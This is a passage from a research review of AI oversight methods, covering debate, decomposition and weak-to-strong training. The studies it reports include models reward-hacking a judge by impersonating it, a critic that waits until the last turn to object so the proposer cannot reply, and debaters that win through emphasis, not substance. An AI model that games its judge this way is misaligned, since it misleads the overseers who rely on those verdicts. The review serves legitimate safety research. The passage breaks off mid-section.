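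Both of Ought's experiments fit this pattern, since the ten-page documents in the relay left out too little and the quotations from the film reviews left out too much. The result for stronger models is a problem for decomposition as an oversight method, because it is supposed to control those models. If they lose more from working in isolated pieces, developers will have to give up some performance to use decomposition. Dividing the work doesn't hurt performance on every task, though. According to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), a phone-operating system's completion rate on longer tasks fell by 26 percentage points when researchers stopped dividing the work among several agents, while on short tasks the division brought no significant gain.

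These newer studies all measure whether a system gets the right answer on tasks that a program or an answer key can check. Ought asked whether people who each see one small piece can supervise work that none of them could check as a whole. Small steps might make such supervision easier, since an overseer can inspect each one. But an overseer who approves every step still has to know that the steps together answer the original question. In the Towers of Hanoi, the researchers' strategy guaranteed that they would.

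A new version of the film-review experiment could test decomposition directly. A trained model would build the trees for texts much longer than a film review and too recent for any model to have seen in training. Some judges would see a whole tree and others only one step, with the same total time per claim for both groups. Decomposition would pass if the single-step judges did at least as well as the whole-tree judges and deeper trees made them more accurate. If the single-step judges did worse even when a reader with unlimited time could confirm that every tree was sound, it would be much harder to blame the people who built the original trees.

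## What reversed the first null results on debate?

In 2022, two years after Ought tested arguments about film reviews, researchers at New York University ran two similar studies with short stories. They gave judges arguments for two rival answers to a question, and the arguments didn't help. By early 2024, two more studies with the same kind of story had reported large gains from debate.

### Ninety seconds with a story

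The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them old science fiction. On the hard questions, most readers with 45 seconds to search the text picked a wrong answer, while readers with unlimited time picked the right one. Debate researchers usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. For example, one question asks about an alien ship's main concern, and the two answers are delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters or delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a reader in a hurry may not be sure of that.

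For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. For each answer, right or wrong, one of them wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

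The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the other questions, adding the arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 4.6 points. Over all questions, accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower with the arguments than with the quotations alone.

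Parrish and colleagues give these percentages without confidence intervals, but three people judged each question in each condition, or about 4,400 judgments per condition for the 1,472 questions in the released data. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 points either way. Even a margin twice as wide would rule out a gain of more than about 2 points, so the null result is informative about these arguments and these judges.

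The judges may hardly have read the arguments, though. Two full-length arguments take at least half a minute to read, yet the median judge took 57 seconds with them and 54 without. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them. A longer time limit probably wouldn't have changed much, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

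### Adding a reply

Parrish and colleagues also suspected a fault in having the two writers work separately, since neither argument pointed out what was wrong with the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later observed that a judge who reads such a debate is in the same position as one who hears two separate consultants.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation within six months. Ten professional writers added replies to the old arguments. The judges were the better half of a pilot group of 32, and they had five minutes per judgment, again with the story in view. They could also abstain, which was the better choice under one payment scheme if they were less than 60% sure, and under the other if they were less than 75% sure. The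 table shows their verdicts after the second turn.

| Incentive to abstain | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak | Quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong | Quotations, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

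None of the differences in accuracy was significant. With only 16 judges, this study was a weaker test than the first, but members of the research team did check the debaters' work. They read four of the stories and rated the arguments for each side between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10 on average. They also found that 90% of the replies on the honest side answered the argument they were meant to answer. The raters weren't independent, but their scores make it harder to blame the null results on bad writing.

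### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues changed many things at once. Twelve of their 19 participants came from the New York University debate team, and participants took turns as debaters and judges. Judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. They could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. They received feedback after every debate, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

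The study had no direct-answering group, but judges stated their opinion before each debate began. In 91% of debates they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance, so they were more or less guessing. After a debate between people, they were right 84% of the time.

| Debaters | Debate | Consultancy | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 | +10 (0 to +21) |
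| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 | −2 (−15 to +10) |

The intervals are calculated from the published percentages and treat every judgment as independent. For people, debate's advantage over consultancy was just significant (p = 0.04), and it remained significant when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. The order of the experiments may have helped debate a little. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 and only developed consultancy in June, so the judges had more practice with debate.

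GPT-4 debaters showed no such advantage, and this comparison is the main source of the idea that debate needs skilled debaters. The evidence is weak. The two differences in the table are about 13 points apart, but the interval for that gap runs from about −4 to +29. About half of the gap also comes from consultancy, where judges' accuracy rose from 74% to 80% when GPT-4 replaced people. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges were right 87% of the time when it tried, compared with 60% when humans tried. Judges were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer.

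GPT-4 was a poor debater too. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared.

### Models that picked their most persuasive draft

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got language models to debate well in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of every speech, and a model playing the judge picked the most persuasive one. Again the judges couldn't see the story, and the software verified quotations from it. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30, and the judges had weeks of practice.

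| Judges | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments, split about evenly between the two. Debate's lead over consultancy is 10 points, with an interval from about 5 to 15 if the judgments were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only 47 questions. The 60% for direct answering comes from a different set of 24 questions, but a gap of 28 points is too large for the change of questions to explain.

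Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strength. Judges found the right answer more often when the models were better at winning debates, but in consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. Supporters of debate had hoped for this pattern, since training would push models to become more persuasive.

Draft selection doesn't explain why these GPT-4 debates did better than the earlier ones, because the first human pilot used plain GPT-4 without it. Debate beat consultancy in every GPT-4 experiment that compared them, with accuracy of at least 86% when judges read a finished transcript. Michael and colleagues got 78% with the same model. Khan and colleagues used different prompts, questions and judges, any of which could explain the gap.

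### What had changed

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 people, with constant feedback | 21 selected people, after weeks of practice |
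| Access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes | In some conditions |
| Length | One argument each | An argument and a reply | 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy and direct answering |
| Effect of debate | 2–3 points worse | 0–3 points worse | 10 points better | 10 and 28 points better |

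Every factor in the table changed between the null results and the positive ones, so the reversal alone can't show which fault, if any, caused the null results. Some of the later results make a few of the possible explanations less likely. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Model judges gained 28 points over direct answering without weeks of practice. They did best after one or two rounds, and debaters in a one-round debate don't reply to each other. So the lack of replies, which Parrish and colleagues named as the fault, probably wasn't the main one.

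That leaves the debaters, the access to the story and the comparison, which is easy to miss. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to quotations helped. If they had compared their full debate with the story alone, they would have found a gain of 2 to 4 points, because the quotations helped. Khan and colleagues tested the same question in a side experiment with a model as judge. The judge did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. This result is consistent with the null results, even though it comes from the most successful debate study.

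### Skilled debaters or hidden evidence?

One reading of this history is that debate was always a good idea but needed better debaters. The other is that hiding the story from judges turned the task into retrieval, and debate helped because debaters supplied the few decisive sentences the judges lacked. On this reading, debate adds little when judges can look for those sentences themselves, as they could in 2022.

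The evidence for the skill explanation is that judges did better with stronger debaters in both later studies. Khan and colleagues also tried two weaker models with human judges, and debate accuracy was lower than in any of their GPT-4 experiments. But better debaters also choose better quotations, so these results fit the retrieval explanation too. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest side had quoted the wrong passages, which was the most common problem. 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on the quotations.

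Debate can still help by bringing out evidence that the judge would otherwise miss. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a lying consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence, because it helps them win. This would help an overseer who can't read a million documents. It doesn't follow that debate helps a weak judge with a hard proof, where the judge can already see every line and the difficulty is finding the wrong one.

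Khan and colleagues had looked for such a benefit and not found it. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself with nothing hidden from the judge, debate beat ordinary prompting on only one of ten benchmarks. GPT-4 debaters also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on tasks such as general-knowledge exam questions. The researchers suspected that the judge wasn't good enough at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with newer models.

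No study in the table kept the debaters the same and changed only the judge's access to the story. Doing so would take little work, because Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments that could be shown to judges who can't see the story. If these judges did nearly as well as those in the later studies, the freelance writers had been good enough and the visible story was the problem. If the judges stayed close to 60%, the writers were the problem. The transcripts that Michael and colleagues released allow the reverse test, in which judges get five minutes with the story as well as a debate between skilled people.

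### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues came closest to such a test by using the same debaters for both kinds of task. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others, on mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, had no hidden text. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models were each used as the judge.

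| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, five text tasks with nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

If good debaters were enough, debate should have helped in both columns. The pattern fits the retrieval explanation better. So does the result that, on the tasks with an article, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could simply read the article. The single significant gain in the last column is weak evidence, because correcting for testing four judges would raise its p-value to about 0.15.

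The two groups of tasks differ in more than access, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of access. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appears in both groups, once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can see and once without it. Comparing those two versions would remove most of the other differences, but the published significance tests compare whole groups of tasks.

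The results without hidden evidence were mixed for several reasons. The weakest judge probably couldn't follow the arguments, and the strongest was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. A judge that already knows something about a question can be talked out of a right answer, which can't happen often when it starts from a guess. Nothing in these debates was verified, whereas a quotation from a hidden story is guaranteed to be real. With 128 questions per task, a true gain of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected.

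Some of the failures seem to be the judge's fault. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other twelve were about common misconceptions, and in half of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited that. The researchers suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models, which developers tune to answer questions directly. This is a fair defence because training a judge would test it. It also implies that the debaters weren't the main problem, at least on the logic puzzles.

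Better debaters didn't help much on these tasks. Neither picking the best of four drafts nor holding three rounds instead of one changed accuracy significantly. In a separate experiment with all four models as debaters, the stronger models raised accuracy a little, mostly where the article was hidden.

### How a coin toss can flatter debate

In both positive studies and in Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. If a consultant argues for the right answer with probability $q$, and the judge is right with probability $a$ when it does and $b$ when it doesn't, the judge's accuracy is

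$$A = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

In Michael and colleagues' consultancies between people, $b$ was about 0.60, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that $a$ was about 0.88. If the consultants had chosen their own side and been right 88% of the time, as Gemini was on the tasks with a hidden article, accuracy would have risen to about 85% with the same $a$ and $b$, eliminating debate's 10-point lead.

A gullible judge makes the effect larger. A judge that always believes the consultant scores 50% under the coin toss, but 88% if the consultant is right 88% of the time. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Its low score in consultancy therefore reflects the coin toss as much as anything a consultant said. The coin toss doesn't affect debate's lead over direct answering in that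 study.

The calculation favors consultancy too much in one respect, because the questions that a consultant gets wrong by itself tend to be harder than average. Kenton and colleagues compared the two methods using only cases in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the tasks with a hidden article, consultancy now led to more accurate verdicts than debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

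With debate, judges still caught the model's wrong answers far more often, though they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. The coin toss is a reasonable way to imitate an adviser who may be lying, as Michael and colleagues intended, but a poor way to estimate what debate would add to a model that usually tries to be right.

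Since 2025, results have remained mixed in experiments where the judge can see everything the debaters see. Elasky and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy in three of five pairings of models.

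## Does training models to debate rescue the idea?

Nearly all of these experiments prompted existing models to debate, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. A supporter of debate can therefore call the null results from prompted models premature.

It is fair to defend the idea by saying the models weren't trained to debate, because researchers can add that training and because doing so could make matters worse. Training rewards whatever convinces the judge, which may be a sounder argument or a more effective trick.

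### Two ways to earn more

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so the model earns 75 points. If it learns to solve ten more problems, and the judge stays as reliable as before, it earns 80. If it instead learns to present its wrong answers so well that the judge accepts 27 of the 30, it earns 90 without solving anything new. A critic is meant to prevent this judge hacking by showing the judge what is wrong with those answers.

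After training, developers would keep the model's answers and discard the debates. Success therefore depends on how often those answers are right, and the judge's accuracy matters only because it affects them. Experiments that assign the debaters their answers can't measure how often a model would choose the right one.

### The first attempts

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI developer Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had failed to engage with an opponent. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on 1,586 questions with known answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%. So the judge had learned something about weighing arguments.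 But stronger debaters did not make it noticeably more accurate, as supporters of debate had hoped they would. Radhakrishnan suspected that models at the time weren't capable enough.

That explanation now looks weaker. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the effect with debaters built on Llama 3 8B, a small model that was probably no more capable than Claude 2. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, was stronger. At each turn the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. They then trained the model to favor the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in a similar way did not clearly change accuracy.

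The researchers also varied what the judge read:

| What the judge read | Right |
| --- | --- |
| A debate, in which each side's second speech could answer the other side | 77% |
| Speeches for both answers, by consultants who never saw each other's | 75% |
| The same speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| One consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time | 68% |

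Hearing both sides, without any exchange between them, accounted for 7 points of the 9-point gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Debates with only one round were just as accurate as longer ones. The most visible change with training was that the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. These results fit the retrieval explanation of the earlier successes better than the theory behind debate, in which the judge learns from attack and reply.

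### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026 a team at Google DeepMind, including several people who worked on Kenton and colleagues' nine-task study, published a much larger test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the generator, which attempted a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic, which objected to the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't learn during training. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. The generator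 started slightly below that and soon passed it.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

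$$\text{MCC}=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers, $p$ is the share that are right, and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1. In the example of 100 questions, the judge starts at 0.53. Once the model has learned its tricks, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so the judge's score falls to 0, although 66 of its 100 verdicts are still correct.

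With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

### How two points become 45%

At its best, the generator solved 74.7% of the test problems with a critic and 72.6% without one. When the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers, it reached 77.3%. The performance gap recovered is therefore

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

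The 45% sounds impressive partly because it is a share of a gap of less than five points. It is also imprecise, since the published intervals imply a range of roughly 15% to 75%. Even that range is too narrow, because the intervals treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

The researchers care more about what happens after the peak, which they could find only because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to summarise long documents would see only the judge's verdicts, which keep getting more favourable while the summaries get worse, and wouldn't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its best accuracy is more useful to that developer than one that peaks two points higher at a time nobody can identify.

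The stability may not all come from the critic. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A generator that learns more slowly will also pick up tricks more slowly. Both roles seem to have mostly stopped improving after about 40% of the training, which suggests that slower learning didn't just delay the tricks. But the three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none of them used the lower learning rate. A run without a critic at that rate would show how much the critic contributed.

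In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. This judge deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the generator could also reply to the critic. When it could reply, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. This result is closer to the theory, in which extra turns make up for a weak judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from rebuttals when they prompted models to debate.

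Training also overrode the players' instructions. By the end of training, critics told to confirm correct solutions conceded as rarely as critics without that instruction, and generators told to give wrong answers were about as accurate as the others. This is perhaps the best support for calling the earlier null results premature, because the incentives have not yet affected how a prompted debater behaves.

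### What does a word limit repair?

In the early runs, the generator's accuracy collapsed when the critic took over. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrain the players.

In the theory, a true answer holds up against every possible reply, but with this judge, true answers lost to false replies that were long and emphatic. A word limit rules out long replies, which leaves fewer that can mislead the judge.

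The word limit is a legitimate repair in several ways. The researchers named a specific fault, fixed it and got the result they wanted at three different limits. Short statements were also part of Irving and colleagues' original game. But the limit excludes true objections that take more than 150 words to explain, so wrong answers whose flaws take that long to explain may survive. The limit may also have to shrink. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated by using bold type and emphatic language, and a more persuasive critic might need only 50 words to do so.

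In a blog post about the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team concedes that the limit may block substantive criticism. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as the generator's answers are correct. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both sides would do best by telling the truth. So training has rescued a narrower idea, that an opponent makes it harder for the generator to get away with wrong answers.

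To test whether needing a word limit counts against the idea, researchers could keep the judge and the limit and train a more capable model. If they have to tighten the limit for each new model, they are hiding the judge's weakness. If 150 words remains safe, or a better judge makes 500 words safe, the limit was a reasonable part of the implementation.

### Better answers from a worse judge

At about the same time, another team trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training with a critic made the solutions more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on correct answers. In the version with four turns, however, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree with a solution at first and then criticise it in the last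 turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones rejects most right answers, but it still gives them four times as much reward on average as wrong ones.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different results to the choice of task. Qwen could already solve most of its problems, so the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, somewhat under 600 words, to leave room for improvement. Gemini still had to learn how to solve its problems and how to criticise solutions. The team that trained Qwen blames the rules of the debate. The critic always spoke last and earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The team suggests penalising false objections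 or having both sides make closing statements at the same time.

DeepMind's basic game had the same two features, and its critic also took over until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. That happened on problems the model hadn't mastered, so an easy task can't be the whole explanation. The word limit may matter more. The 768-token cap also applied to the Qwen critic's statements, so they could be nearly four times as long as DeepMind's highest limit allowed. Running the Qwen game with 150-word critiques would be an easy way to test this. The Qwen results come from a single run, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

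### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment selected the best of many solutions and critiques instead of training the models. Adding a critic helped, but strengthening it made no detectable difference. DeepMind reports a seemingly opposite result from its early experiments, where a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The team concluded that the solver and critic have to train together.

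Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider its result conclusive. Its main analysis covered 28 questions, the debaters couldn't reason before speaking, and the judge answered in a single token. The researchers' estimates also became noisier as they selected more strongly among critiques, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

The two results may also be compatible. Selection only chooses among answers a model already gives, whereas training can teach the model a trick that works on every question. When DeepMind trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to please the judge transferred to new problems better than the ability to solve them. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough against selected answers, but not against a generator that can learn to get round it.

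*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a null result from training that is much weaker evidence about the idea. It tested a newer protocol in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover picks the subclaim whose probability looks most wrong. With small Llama models, neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, not to scale alone.

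However, Guan and Hou's own measurements show that the prover stayed almost identical to the original model in the main experiment, where they updated it only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in all. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment couldn't show what behavior the incentives would produce, so this was an implementation failure. Guan and Hou also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and don't regard their result as a refutation.

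### Training the judge instead

The critic in DeepMind's study was apparently better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than at convincing the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely in response to the critic, or its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

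A toy experiment suggests what might happen if the judge could learn too. Irving and colleagues' original paper included a game in which a judge tries to identify a picture from a few pixels that the agents reveal. Other researchers have since rebuilt the game with players that search all possible moves. In their version, the judge sees only 4 of a picture's 36 squares.

When the judge had practised only on random squares, the answers from a single agent (consultancy) became 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate, depending on the pictures, as the agent got better at choosing what to show. Accuracy stayed roughly level with debate. The researchers then used a faster, approximate search and trained judges on the squares that the players actually chose, and debate's clear advantage disappeared. When the judge also knew which answer the agent was defending, accuracy on handwritten digits was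 about 94% with both consultancy and the best form of debate.

In this game, debate mostly seems to have stopped the agent from exploiting an unprepared judge. That is useful, but in theory, debate should let a weak judge settle questions beyond its own ability. There is little to argue about in four squares of a picture, so the result may not carry over to mathematics, but DeepMind's judge was frozen too, and its results could have the same explanation. Researchers could test this by training the judge on solved problems during the run, with and without a critic. In practice, developers can train a judge only on questions whose answers they know, and would have to hope that the skill transfers to other questions.

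### What sets the pace of hacking?

Whether a better judge would solve the problem for long depends on what makes a judge easy to fool. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of oversight in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a given skill gap between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method succeeded less often as that system became stronger. If the gap matters most, developers will need a better judge for every new model. If the judge's own ability matters more, one good judge could work for several generations of models.

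Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings and without a critic. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had shown that training a model against its own judgments can make its answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. Wang found the same with separate judges, which accepted more and more answers even though no pairing raised the model's accuracy by more than 4 points. For example, one of the better judges accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

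Wang measured a judge's ability by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one before training began. More capable judges ended up less thoroughly fooled (a correlation of −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The gap between judge and model correlated more weakly with how thoroughly the judge was fooled (−0.30, from −0.80 to +0.34). In one comparison that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts.

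Wang can't formally separate the two explanations with only 12 pairings. In 11 of those pairings, the judge was also at least as large as the model, but oversight needs to work when the judge is weaker.

Even judges of similar size differed widely. Among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training eventually led the Qwen judge to accept about 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. All of DeepMind's runs used the same judge model, so the critic's benefit could be much larger or smaller with a different one.

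## Does partial recovery in weak-to-strong training show a limit of the idea?

Weak-to-strong training needs no judge, but the strong model (the student) can still learn mistakes from the weaker model that labels its examples (the teacher). In most experiments the student has done better than its teacher but worse than it would have with correct labels. This shortfall could come from a limit on what weak supervision can do or from the training methods. The methods were the cause in at least one case, because in 2026 a team closed nearly all of the shortfall with the same models and data.

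### How the score can mislead

The formula for the performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 68% of the time, and the ceiling (the strong model's score with correct labels) is 80%, the PGR is 8/20, or 0.4. As EleutherAI points out, a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

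The PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small, as it was for the 45% recovered through debate training. If the ceiling were 64%, an error of two points in the student's accuracy would move the PGR by 0.5 instead of 0.1. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone can shift an accuracy near 68% by almost three points. A badly trained ceiling model also inflates the PGR. If poor training had left the ceiling in the first example at 72%, the same student's PGR would be 0.67.

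Similar scores can also reflect very different gains. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B on science questions with labels from either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B. Qwen-14B recovered 46% of the gap with GPT-2 as its teacher, a gain of 13.2 points, and 45% with Qwen-1.8B, a gain of only 4.3 points. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one well-known method scored −11% with GPT-2, meaning that the student did worse than its teacher, and +33% with Qwen-1.8B.

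### What OpenAI found in 2023

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. How much the student recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Plain training on the teacher's labels | With the best additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, with the smallest teacher and largest student |
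| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Clearly higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | 30–40%, but only by using correct answers to decide when to stop |

On the language benchmarks, the improvement came from a training objective that also rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In the earlier comparison with a parent correcting French homework, this lets the child ignore corrections the child is sure are wrong. Training through a series of intermediate-sized models, each teaching the next, helped in chess but brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on the preference task. No method worked in every setting.

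Some of the shortfall came from training for too long. With unlimited data, plain training should lead the student to imitate its teacher perfectly, which gives a PGR of 0. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language benchmarks, but researchers need the correct answers to find that point.

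Burns and colleagues also named two ways their experiments differ from people supervising a superhuman model, both of which could make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. In the experiments, however, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors. Second, GPT-4 was probably trained on human answers to similar questions, whereas a superhuman model may have abilities that no text demonstrates. As a first test of this second difference, the team used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach image models pretrained without labels, and those students still clearly outperformed AlexNet.

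The 2023 scores could therefore underestimate what weak labels can achieve on these tasks and overestimate the results with human teachers.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described a much broader search for methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and their teacher was the far smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. OpenAI's plain training had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on this task.

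Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. These included training on all of the teacher's labels, training on only the confident ones, and rewarding the student for critiques that helped the teacher. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, with the same models and data. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the training examples. The agents shared findings and code, and a server scored the predictions they submitted. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

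The comparison between people and Claude was uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and spent many more hours on the problem. But it would have been wrong to conclude after the first week that weak labels could recover only a quarter of this gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) also reports nearly complete recovery. It uses a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, which of the teacher's labels are correct. The student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct, and can then become the teacher of the next model.

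### How one of the methods corrects its teacher

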